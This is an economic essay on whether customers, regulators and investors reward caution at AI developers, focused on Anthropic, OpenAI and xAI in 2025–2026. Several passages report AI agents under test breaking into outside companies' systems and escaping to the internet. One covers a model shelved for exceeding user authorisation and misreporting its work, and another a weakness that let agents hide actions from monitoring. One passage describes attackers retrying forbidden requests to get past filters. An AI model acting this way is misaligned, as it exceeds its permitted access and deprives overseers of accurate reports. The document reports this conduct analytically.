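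The evidence that competition encourages cheating is better than the evidence that cheating pays. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that compared carmakers' actual emissions with the legal standards and found more cheating where competition was fiercer.

Yudkowsky and Soares say only that it isn't obvious that a culture of cutting corners has made these companies less competitive. That claim is reasonable for Volkswagen but doubtful for Boeing. Punishment can also come late. Volkswagen cheated from 2008 to 2015 before it was punished, which is longer than the mass market for AI chatbots has existed.

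They think AI is no exception, and cite a July 2025 headline about xAI winning a contract from the US Department of Defense while its chatbot was still calling itself Adolf Hitler. The contract shows that one large customer was willing to overlook a scandal, but it is weak evidence of how xAI will fare against more careful rivals.

### Customers, regulators and courts

The table sets the cases side by side.

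| Case | Who was most at risk | Could buyers see the precaution? | What happened to sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford's safety campaign | Buyers and their passengers | Mostly | Little clear effect |
| Tylenol recall | Buyers | Yes | Collapsed, then largely recovered |
| New York garages | The public | Yes, and many disliked it | Drivers who failed were less likely to return |
| Credit ratings | Investors | Companies saw their ratings and wanted high ones | Grew strongly as ratings apparently got worse |
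| Boeing 737 MAX | Passengers | Hardly | Fell sharply during the grounding |
| Volkswagen diesels | The public | No | Little lasting effect worldwide |

Customers rewarded caution most clearly when it protected them and they could see it, though even then the reward could be small, as Ford found. When the danger was to other people, customers were indifferent to caution or avoided it, and better information would not have changed their interests. A few famous cases can't establish a general rule, since companies tend to become famous for unusual outcomes. But the pattern is what we would expect from the earlier comparison of legal drafting tests with a weapons filter.

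Even the successes owed a good deal to the law. Some of Ford's customers chose to buy seat belts, but federal rules put them in every new American car from 1968. Even so, only about 14 percent of Americans wore them in 1984, when New York became the first state to require them to be worn. Ronan calculated that the delay after Ford's retreat led to 200,000 more deaths over ten years. The calculation uses Ford's estimate that universal belts would halve road deaths, and it assumes that nearly everybody would have worn them. Customers deserve more of the credit for Tylenol's recovery, though regulators made its competitors pay for seals too.

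Regulators and courts also imposed most of the costs that companies bore for cutting corners. Boeing's deliveries collapsed because governments would not let the MAX fly. Independent researchers and regulators uncovered Volkswagen's fraud, and much of the €30 billion went on fines and court settlements. Without those researchers and regulators, customers would have kept buying the cars, since most were happy with how they drove.

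These cases suggest that customers can sometimes make it worthwhile for a company to protect them, but that regulation and liability provide nearly all the incentive to protect anyone else. In none of these cases did a large group of customers pay extra to protect other people.

Rules still have to be enforced, however. New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits of its garages in 2010 and revoked or suspended 175 licences, which affected fewer than 2 percent of garages. Stricter limits can also fail. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. The limit of one unset indicator on newer cars seems to have worked better, because it made the test harder to cheat. Regulatory pressure may have helped with credit ratings too. *Does competition improve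 sovereign credit rating quality* found that this pressure weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

AI regulation could also recreate the problem seen with garages and rating agencies. If a law required every developer to hire an outside auditor, auditors would compete for the business of the companies they judge. A developer could then look for the most lenient auditor, as drivers in New York do with garages. A regulator could reduce that risk by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a common fee.

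## What business customers of AI developers pay for

Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer and sells mostly to businesses, so if caution wins customers, the effect should show in its sales. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, nearly twelve times the 2024 figure, and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Anthropic updated its prospectus in November 2026 to add third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

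### Anthropic's growth beside OpenAI's

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue, $ billion | Growth on the quarter before |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | about 1.4 | |
| October to December 2025 | about 2.0 | about 45% |
| January to March 2026 | 4.7 | about 130% |
| April to June 2026 | 11.6 | 144% |
| July to September 2026 | 17.0 | 47% |

Anthropic published the last two revenue figures. The others are calculated by subtraction from its totals for longer periods. The calculated figures for 2025 are approximate because the company gave its nine-month growth only as about 1,200 percent.

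OpenAI has not opened its accounts in this way, and reports of its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) conflict. In autumn 2026 some put it at about $50 billion and others at nearly $70 billion. An unnamed source cited by Reuters, as relayed by The Paypers (2026), said OpenAI had told investors that its run rate had reached $50 billion and would rise to $70 billion by the end of the year. The higher figure may come from confusing this forecast with the current run rate, but this is a guess.

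Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, comes to about $68 billion, so the company had probably overtaken OpenAI or drawn level. Anthropic certainly grew faster. OpenAI's finance chief said its run rate passed $20 billion in 2025, so it rose about 2.5-fold by the following autumn, or 3.5-fold using the higher figure for that autumn. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about eightfold over roughly the same period.

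The two companies may not count sales the same way. Nearly half of Anthropic's sales go through Amazon and Google, which sell its models to their own cloud customers and keep a fee. Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and the fee as an expense. In 2025 the fees came to about 16 cents per dollar of those sales, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). At that rate, subtracting the fees would lower Anthropic's revenue by about 8 percent, too little to change the comparison much.

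Anthropic's growth is evidence against the prediction that caution would quickly ruin a company. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI provides less evidence about whether caution helped, because OpenAI also spends money on precaution and nobody outside the two companies knows how much either spends.

### Why businesses chose Claude

The most common explanation for Anthropic's rise is that its Claude models are good at writing software. The Paypers names Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, as a particular source of growth. A November 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures supports this explanation, though Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and has an interest in the result. The survey of 495 people who make decisions about AI spending at US companies put Anthropic's share of business spending on language models at 40 percent, up from 12 percent in 2023. In coding its share was 54 percent, according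 to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. AllMind expected Anthropic's prospectus to replace these numbers, but it can do so only in part, because one company's accounts cannot show its share of a market.

If the survey is roughly right, Anthropic was weaker outside coding. If coding made up half of all business spending on language models, Anthropic's share of the other half would have been 26 percent. A reputation for safety should help at least as much with legal or medical work, where mistakes can hurt people, as with software, so an advantage concentrated in coding looks more like the result of a better product. Programmers can also check much of what they buy by running the code to see whether it works.

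Anthropic's existing customers account for most of its growth. The company reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that businesses already buying from it a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Its total revenue grew about thirteenfold over the same year. If the two figures cover the same periods and all customers, those older customers provide more than two-thirds of current revenue. They knew of Anthropic's reputation when they first signed, so reputation alone does not explain the later ninefold increase well, though it may have made them willing to hand over more sensitive work. In June, the investment-data firm PitchBook (2026) badly underestimated this growth, putting net revenue retention at 140 to 170 percent.

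Anthropic also tells investors that many sales begin with one employee who tries Claude on their own and then presses their employer to adopt it. The New Republic quotes the company's description of individual users as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine." These employees have found Claude useful, but few can have any idea how well Anthropic tests for rare disasters.

Price is a weaker explanation. It was one of customers' two main complaints in the summer of 2026 about Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. AllMind gives the price of version 5.1 as $10 per million tokens (word fragments) the model reads and $50 per million it writes. Meanwhile, OpenAI cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that usage rose as a result. Businesses respond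 to price, but recently that seems to have helped OpenAI.

Selling through the cloud providers surely helps, because a company that already has a contract with Amazon can add Claude without vetting a new supplier. Anthropic claims in the prospectus that this gives it a reach that a single organisation would struggle to match. But the cloud providers handled 47 percent of its sales in 2025 and 48 percent in the first nine months of 2026, so its direct sales grew almost as quickly as its sales through them. Cloud distribution may explain why Anthropic is large, but not why it grew so much faster in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gives most of the credit to Anthropic's early decision to concentrate on business customers.

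Growth slowed in the third quarter after OpenAI and others released stronger models, and thezvi attributes much of the slowdown to a period in which Claude had lost its lead in practical quality. Customers who bought mainly for safety would have had less reason to care about that lead. This evidence is rough, however. The table shows growth of 47 percent for the quarter, close to the rate at the end of 2025, so the unusual period may have been the spring.

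Anthropic's reputation may still help it win customers. The company evidently thinks the reputation is worth displaying, since the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) refers to its commitment to AI safety and responsibility. A bank might also shortlist Anthropic because of its reputation, then choose its model because it performs best. The bank would name performance as its reason for buying, even though Anthropic would have had no chance without the reputation. Nobody could detect this influence from sales figures.

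### What purchasing departments ask for

Before a large company signs with any software supplier, its security staff usually want an outside auditor's report on how the supplier protects data, and its lawyers want to know who pays if something goes wrong. The leading AI developers promise in their business contracts to defend customers against claims that a model's output infringes copyright. This promise protects the customer, but it also gives the developer a reason to avoid harming the authors and artists who might sue.

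Some industries have their own requirements. American hospitals need contracts that bind a supplier to health-privacy law, and Anthropic offers its most capable models under such contracts only in certain configurations.

The most detailed public account of what large buyers want comes from Anthropic itself, in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The company consulted more than 100 customers about how it could monitor the use of its models. They included banks, law firms and a quarter of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue. Their requests were practical:

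- They wanted records of their conversations with the models to stay on computers they controlled, locked with their own encryption keys.
- They wanted their own staff to review anything suspicious, because legal documents and drug-safety reports are subject to strict rules about who may read them.
- They wanted to avoid adding another company to the list of those that hold their data, since each addition means changing contracts and notifying their own customers.
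- They wanted any automated monitoring to meet the standards of their regulators.

One group of banks worked out what it would need before running the most capable models. It asked who holds the data, who holds the keys, what automated review can see, and when a person may look. These questions all concern the banks' control of their own information, not whether the developer would let a stranger use the same model to build a weapon. They do not show that the banks never think about catastrophes, because Anthropic was asking about data storage and the page reporting the questions is also an advertisement for the system that resulted.

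Buyers also want a supplier whose service will stay available. Zapier, which sells software for linking other programs, polled 500 US executives and found that 47 percent of enterprises would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) reports the poll and quotes a software executive on a shutdown in the summer of 2026. Anthropic had to block foreign nationals from its top models and could comply in time only by switching them off for everyone. The executive said that companies that had prepared for the loss of a supplier barely noticed, while the rest scrambled. The worry about losing a supplier is reasonable, though Zapier and the executive's firm both have products to sell to worried customers.

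This demand for continuity works against some of the most important precautions. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw may need to withdraw a model the same day, and one that promises to pause if its tests go badly is telling customers that its next model could be late. A company that depends on the model will count both against the developer. A careful developer can reduce the problem by keeping an older model ready as a replacement, although that also costs money.

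Businesses object even to safeguards that never interrupt the service. In September 2026 Anthropic was trying to loosen some of its safeguards on Fable and a related, more restricted model, Mythos, because customers complained that the models refused too many requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). These complaints resemble those of the users who left over the weapons filter in the invented example. Responding to them need not make the models more dangerous, because a developer can improve its filter so that it refuses fewer harmless requests and still stops as many harmful ones. But customers notice only the refusals, so they put the same pressure on a developer whether it improves the filter or simply weakens it.

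### The data retention rule for Fable

Anthropic's rule of keeping Fable and Mythos customers' data for 30 days is the closest thing to a market test of a single precaution. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* explains that the rule overrode the company's existing zero data retention agreements, under which it had promised to store nothing. The rule changed nothing for other business customers or for consumers, whose data Anthropic already kept.

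The safety case for the rule is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If a filter stops 99 percent of such attempts, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 300 has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A system that deletes each request right after checking it can't detect the pattern. Spying or extortion campaigns spread over several sessions are hard to catch for the same reason.

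Two later developments weaken Ben Thompson's suspicion that Anthropic would eventually train its models on the data. OpenAI began building its own system to detect misuse across related requests, even though it had good reason to call the rule unnecessary. Anthropic later redesigned its monitoring so that customers could hold the data and the keys, and a company that wanted the data for training would have been reluctant to give up access to it.

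Customers disliked the rule immediately. By June 10, Microsoft had removed Fable 5 from the models its own employees could choose in its Copilot assistant because the rule conflicted with its data policy (InfoQ, 2026), though it still offered the model to customers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which measures AI models' abilities with secret test questions, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept a copy of the questions. Many businesses declined to use the model at all, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*.

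Anthropic wrote in a report that August that the policy could harm its business, "especially if competitors do not follow" (Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). Competitors did not follow, and on August 19 OpenAI said that it could serve its most advanced models to businesses without keeping their data and was testing its new monitoring system with early customers (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). On September 1 Anthropic announced that it would replace the policy. An early version of the replacement reached customers in late November, a few days after Anthropic's shares began trading.

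Complaints from Anthropic's own customers were probably enough to start its work on an alternative, though OpenAI's offer may have sped it up. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* presents the alternative as a response to that offer, but news that Anthropic was developing it came out one day after OpenAI's announcement, and no company designs such a system in a day. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that an Anthropic executive told CNBC the company had spent hundreds of hours on the alternative with customers.

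### What the replacement gave up

Under the new system, customers still have to keep their data for 30 days, but they can store it in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software scans the data from time to time for signs of serious misuse. If it finds any, it sends the customer an alert with the relevant details. Anthropic also receives an alert, but cannot look at the data behind it. The company charges nothing for the system and expects the customer's storage bill to be trivial.

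This protects the customer about as well as the old rule did. If a thief uses a bank's stolen password to run attacks through Claude, the bank wants to know and will act on the warning. Outsiders may be worse protected. If an employee misuses the model with his manager's approval, the alert goes to the company he works for, which decides what to do about it. Anthropic would have to respond to a warning it could not investigate. A campaign that spreads its requests over several customers' accounts may also be harder to recognise when each customer's data is stored separately, unless Anthropic can combine the alerts. Large banks and law firms are unlikely attackers, so the loss may be small.

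From September until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable without retaining any of their data. Anthropic says effective detection requires storing data for a meaningful time, so for nearly three months it suspended a precaution for these customers that it still considered necessary. This suspension is the closest documented example of customers making a developer less careful, and it came through a change in the company's policy rather than a loss of market share.

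This episode could also support the view that caution wins customers. Customers asked Anthropic to monitor without taking their data, not to stop monitoring, and within half a year two rival developers had designed ways to do that. If the systems work, competition has made this precaution much less burdensome for customers, and so easier to keep. Neither company has yet shown that its system works. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, written before either system was widely available, neither company had explained how its software could read data that the company could not see, and neither had published an independent audit. Businesses were choosing between the two based on announcements. Monitoring is a credence quality, one that buyers cannot verify even after purchase, but their lawyers can at least write a promise to keep no data into a contract.

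### How much the rule cost Anthropic

Anthropic lost some sales of Fable because of the rule, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many. According to thezvi, Anthropic discusses Fable's retention problem in the prospectus. He lists the problem among the possible causes of the slow third quarter, along with weaker models and a seasonal dip in use. All three occurred at the same time, so the revenue figures don't show how much each contributed.

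The loss depends on three quantities:

lost share of revenue = share from affected customers × part they would have spent on Fable × part of that spending that went to rivals

If customers with zero-retention contracts provided 20 percent of revenue, wanted to spend 30 percent of their budgets on Fable, and took half of that money elsewhere, Anthropic would have lost 3 percent of its revenue, or about $500 million in the third quarter. All three figures are invented, but the share taken elsewhere was probably well below 100 percent, because Anthropic did not apply the rule to its latest Opus model. A bank that refused Fable could still buy Opus, so counting the companies that turned Fable down overstates the damage.

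Even a small loss of sales can change a company's behaviour if the sales were to important customers. About five-sixths of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from customers who pay by usage, who can move work to another model without cancelling anything. Banks and hospitals also have much of the sensitive work that developers most want to win, so Anthropic had reason to worry about where that work would go the following year as well as about the sales it was already losing.

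Economists often measure demand for a single feature with a choice experiment, which would avoid the problem of several causes arriving together. Researchers show buyers pairs of contracts that differ at random in price, accuracy, data terms and safeguards, and ask which they would sign. The value that buyers place on a safeguard is then

willingness to pay = effect of the safeguard on choice / effect of one dollar on choice

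If an audited safeguard against weapons misuse raised the log-odds of a buyer choosing a contract by 0.10, and each extra dollar per user per month lowered them by 0.05, the average buyer would pay $2 per user per month for the safeguard. People tend to be more generous in hypothetical choice experiments than in real purchases, because they aren't spending money. An experiment on purchasing managers would therefore be more informative if it found little demand than if it found a lot.

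### A few large customers

Anthropic depends heavily on its largest customers, though less than it did. In 2025, two customers each provided 12 percent of its revenue. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer provided more than 10 percent and the top five together provided about 25 percent, according to ITPro. That share is roughly $8 billion. The New Republic says that two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, account for about a fifth of revenue, which fits the newer figures only if each provides just under 10 percent. Anthropic has also added many medium-sized buyers. More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, compared with more than 950 a year earlier.

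A customer that pays a developer more than a billion dollars can ask for changes that a small one cannot. It could use that power for or against precaution. Southwest Airlines used its size to obtain a promise from Boeing that discouraged simulator training for pilots. In a milder case, Microsoft would not accept a safeguard on Fable for its own staff but was willing to sell the model, with the safeguard, to others.

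Banks are the most promising exception. Criminals attack them constantly and will use AI models to do it, so a bank has a selfish interest in how carefully developers monitor their other customers. An individual bank still gains little by choosing a careful supplier, because criminals can use a careless one. But the largest American banks already cooperate through the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, one of the groups that helped Anthropic design its new system. If its members agreed to buy only from developers that monitor all their customers for serious attacks, a careless developer would lose the whole group's business at once. The monitoring would also protect hospitals and power companies. The banks would still have no special reason to pay for a safeguard against biological weapons.

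## What AI developers have paid for caution and for incidents

The data retention rule was a modest precaution, and Anthropic replaced it within half a year. Developers have taken larger precautions, such as keeping a working chatbot off the market or refusing a government's terms. Several developers have also had accidents that more care might have prevented. If competition removes cautious developers, the precautions should have cost them more than the accidents did.

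### Claude in 2022

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 employees and a working chatbot, Claude. *Anthropic* (Singh, 2026) describes how the staff debated whether to release it. Some feared that if it succeeded, other labs would rush out their own chatbots with little testing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, shared enough of this fear to hold Claude back. The race to release chatbots began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. Anthropic formally introduced Claude the following March.

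Nobody knows how much Anthropic lost by delaying its chatbot. ChatGPT became the best-known chatbot, and Anthropic missed the chance to be first at a time when the attention would have helped it. Nineteen days before ChatGPT came out, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed. Its founder had led a $580 million investment in Anthropic in April 2022.

Anthropic then put Claude into products that people already used at work, and it later made a lot of money from business customers. By contrast, more than 70 percent of ChatGPT's use is for personal tasks such as search and tutoring, according to Observer. If losing the consumer market pushed Anthropic towards businesses, the delay may have cost it little money. However, Daniela Amodei, its president, says Anthropic chose business customers because they best suit its values.

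The public benefit was probably small too. If Anthropic had launched at the end of August, the rush that followed ChatGPT might have begun three months earlier. One small company could hardly have delayed the rush longer than that, because OpenAI could launch whenever it liked. Two years later, Amodei told a reporter he suspected the decision not to launch had been right.

### The Pentagon's ban

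The government penalized Anthropic much more visibly for refusing to let the Department of War use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. On March 3 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The designation allows the government to keep Claude out of its own offices and out of contractors' work for the department.

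Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results. In August a federal court in California threw out one as unlawful retaliation against the company for speaking publicly. On September 25 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, and on November 18 the government urged it to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would take the case. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

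The panel's reasoning stands for now. The judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). They noted that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without meaning harm, while the dissenting judge thought the law required bad intent.

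*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. The majority was satisfied that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. But every developer trains its own models and can usually update them. Anthropic differed in its willingness to refuse, and a customer who wants the answer sees a safeguard that makes a model refuse as a defect.

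The direct loss was small. The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, about four days of Anthropic's revenue at the time. The designation could cost far more by driving away contractors. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on Anthropic's AI and does a tenth of its work for the Pentagon. Anthropic loses $1 million if the company can keep that work separate, but the whole $10 million if running two AI systems is too much trouble.

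According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end. It says customers may put off buying, buy nothing, or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that Anthropic has lost business. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in each of the first two quarters of 2026, so any customers it lost were few compared with those it gained.

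The company could also afford the fight. At the end of June it held almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi, although it had promised to spend several times that amount on computing power over the next decade. A smaller developer with one large government customer might have had to give in.

OpenAI later took over the Pentagon work, according to Observer, so the military still had a leading model. The greater effect may be on what other developers are willing to refuse. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the department dislikes could bring a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic also argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment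 for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

This differs from ordinary market selection because the government can restrict what other customers buy, while a private customer who dislikes a safeguard can only take its own money elsewhere. The episode shows that caution can hurt a developer when a government objects to it, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when only private customers object.

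### Mythos and the cost of holding back a model

Anthropic has also kept Mythos, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, off general sale. By June 2026 it was available only to vetted organisations, including NATO and Samsung, in roughly 15 countries. Daniela Amodei said defenders needed a head start because another company would release a similar model if Anthropic did not. OpenAI offered its competing service, Daybreak, in tiers that depend on how it has verified the user.

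Anthropic has not published an estimate of the sales it gave up, and they may be lower than they appear. Amodei says the company prefers having slightly more demand than it can serve to paying for computing power it can't use. If customers already want more than its chips can supply, Anthropic can use the chips that aren't running Mythos to meet other demand.

Suppose a chip would earn $10 an hour running Mythos for the general public and earns $8 an hour running an older model. Restricting Mythos then costs Anthropic $2 an hour per chip, whereas a developer whose chips would otherwise sit idle would lose nearly $10. A shortage of computing power therefore makes holding back a model cheaper. This calculation leaves out customers who move to a rival and never return, whose loss could make the true cost much higher.

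The restriction may even have helped Anthropic's reputation, since a model too dangerous to sell freely sounds impressive. The Pentagon was still interested in Mythos after the designation, which the former officials cited as a sign of what the government was losing.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also entered outside companies' systems during tests. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

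OpenAI and Anthropic both responded by stopping some of their work.

| Developer | What it stopped or held back | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, as it announced in August | Two weeks |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments, as it announced in August | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, after another escape in September | Until October 1 |
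| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 |

According to OpenAI, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet on September 20, so the September pause that followed lasted at most 11 days. A pause of that length would use up less than a fifth of the two-month lead imagined earlier.

Customers got GPT-6.2, the new Astra model, between two and a half and seven weeks after they would have got GPT-6.1, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to release GPT-6.1. In the meantime, Anthropic was selling Opus 5.5, which thezvi considered clearly the best model available. When GPT-6.2 came out, OpenAI said that it beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). When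 the lead can change this quickly, any delay looks expensive, but a company that falls behind also has a chance to catch up.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold back GPT-6.1. The company said the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised, or at telling them what kind of work it had done. A business would worry about both faults, because an agent that exceeds its instructions can delete the wrong files or spend money it shouldn't. Shelving the model also protected outsiders, but a developer that cared only about profit might have made the same choice.

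The new limits on training are better evidence that OpenAI gave something up to protect other people. It now trains its frontier models with no live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their confinement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the new requirements slow the release of models. This is OpenAI's own account, published the day after GPT-6.2 came out, while the company was trying to raise money. It does not give the length of the delays.

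It is less certain whether the changes work. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported in October that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the fixes.

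### What customers and investors did afterwards

Customers did not leave in large numbers. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, and because most of it comes from customers who pay by usage, that growth also roughly tracks their use of its models. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors its growth had sped up after it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, less than two months after the Hugging Face break-in.

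These figures don't rule out a moderate loss. If the incidents cost Anthropic 5 percent of the revenue it would otherwise have earned that quarter, its growth without them would have been roughly 55 percent. Its quarterly growth over the previous year had ranged from about 45 to 144 percent, so nobody could detect a 5 percent loss from the total.

OpenAI also launched Astra and cut some of its prices, and Anthropic released new models and dropped its unpopular data rule. Any of these changes could have outweighed customers' alarm. Economists would normally compare the companies with a similar one that had no incident, but four of the largest developers had incidents within a few months of one another.

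Investors placed a higher value on both companies after the incidents than before.

| Developer | Valuation in June 2026 | Valuation in November 2026, before new money | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $965 billion | About $1.4 trillion | About 45% |
| OpenAI | Roughly $900 billion | $1.25 trillion, which OpenAI was seeking | About 39% |

WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share sale implied a value of about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's November figure is that value minus the about $105 billion that the company received for new shares. OpenAI's figure is only a target, and investors might pay less.

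The table therefore shows no sign of a large penalty for the incidents, but it doesn't rule out a small one, since both valuations might otherwise have risen further. Anthropic's larger increase doesn't show that investors preferred the more careful company, because its revenue had also grown much faster than OpenAI's.

Prospective buyers' estimates of Anthropic's value in the weeks before the share sale are more informative. In early October, buyers already knew about the summer's incidents and estimated that the company was worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed them on its finances, and again after technology shares fell sharply on November 5. Both reductions followed financial news. Demand was still strong enough for Anthropic to sell its shares above the price range it had first proposed.

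For a more precise answer, economists could measure how a developer's share price moves on the day an accident becomes public:

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movement

Suppose the market falls 1 percent that day, and the developer's shares usually move twice as much as the market. If the shares fall 6 percent, the abnormal return is −4 percent. Anthropic's market value was about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, and for a company of that size the loss would be about $52 billion. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares in July, but Anthropic's have traded since November 19, so economists will be able to measure how its next accident affects its share price.

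Some of Anthropic's new shareholders will have little room to react, however. The research firm Intropic estimates that index funds will buy up to 30 percent of the offered shares by the end of the year, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). These funds buy whatever is in an index, in proportions set by its rules, so they will hold any developer in the index regardless of how careful it is.

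### xAI after the Grok scandals

xAI had a different kind of trouble, because its scandals involved a product already on sale. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler. Around the following New Year, users had Grok make sexualised pictures of real women and children, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. xAI nonetheless raised $20 billion from investors that January, and Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, absorbed it soon afterwards. SpaceX then raised $75 billion in a record share sale in June.

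The SpaceX share sale is weak evidence of how investors viewed Grok, because they were also buying a rocket maker and a satellite internet service. xAI's own fundraising is better evidence that the company could raise money despite the scandals. It does not show that the scandals were harmless, because investors might have paid more without them.

Much of the AI division's new business comes from Anthropic, which rents computing power from it. In June, Observer put the price at $1.25 billion a month. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that under later agreements, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month (about $37 billion a year) once all the capacity is running, which Anthropic expects in December. Under those agreements, its payments could total as much as $120.5 billion by some point in 2029.

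A developer would be less likely to rent out so much computing power if its own models were in heavy demand, so the deal suggests that Grok attracted fewer customers than SpaceX had hoped. Outsiders cannot tell whether customers stayed away because of Grok's scandals or its quality. SpaceX profits anyway because computing power is scarce. Anthropic, founded to be more careful than its rivals, is now paying a rival with a much worse reputation for safety, and SpaceX could use the money to build the next version of Grok.

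Recklessness did not ruin xAI, but there is little sign that it won customers. The case best fits the view that owners can choose how cautious to be, because Musk could keep funding Grok whether or not customers approved.

### Accidents that hurt the whole industry

Even if customers react to an accident, they may punish companies that didn't cause it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could damage the industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, as quoted in Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic could then lose business because of an accident at OpenAI.

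Suppose an industry has three developers of equal size, and a careless one loses 30 percent of its business after an accident. Whether it falls behind the other two depends on how much business they lose or gain.

| What happens to the other two | Careless developer's share afterwards | Change in each careful developer's business |
|---|---|---|
| They gain the customers it lost | 23% | +15% |
| They neither gain nor lose | 26% | 0% |
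| They each lose 20% as the public turns against AI | 30% | −20% |

The careless developer began with 33 percent of the market. In the last row, it loses almost none of that share, while the careful developers suffer heavily from an accident they did not cause.

If each developer started with 100 units of business, preventing the accident in that row would have saved the industry 70. The developer that took the precaution would have kept only 30 of those units, and its rivals would have kept the other 40 without paying for it. Each developer therefore has less reason to prevent accidents than the industry as a whole. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures, leaving risks that its own efforts cannot remove, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

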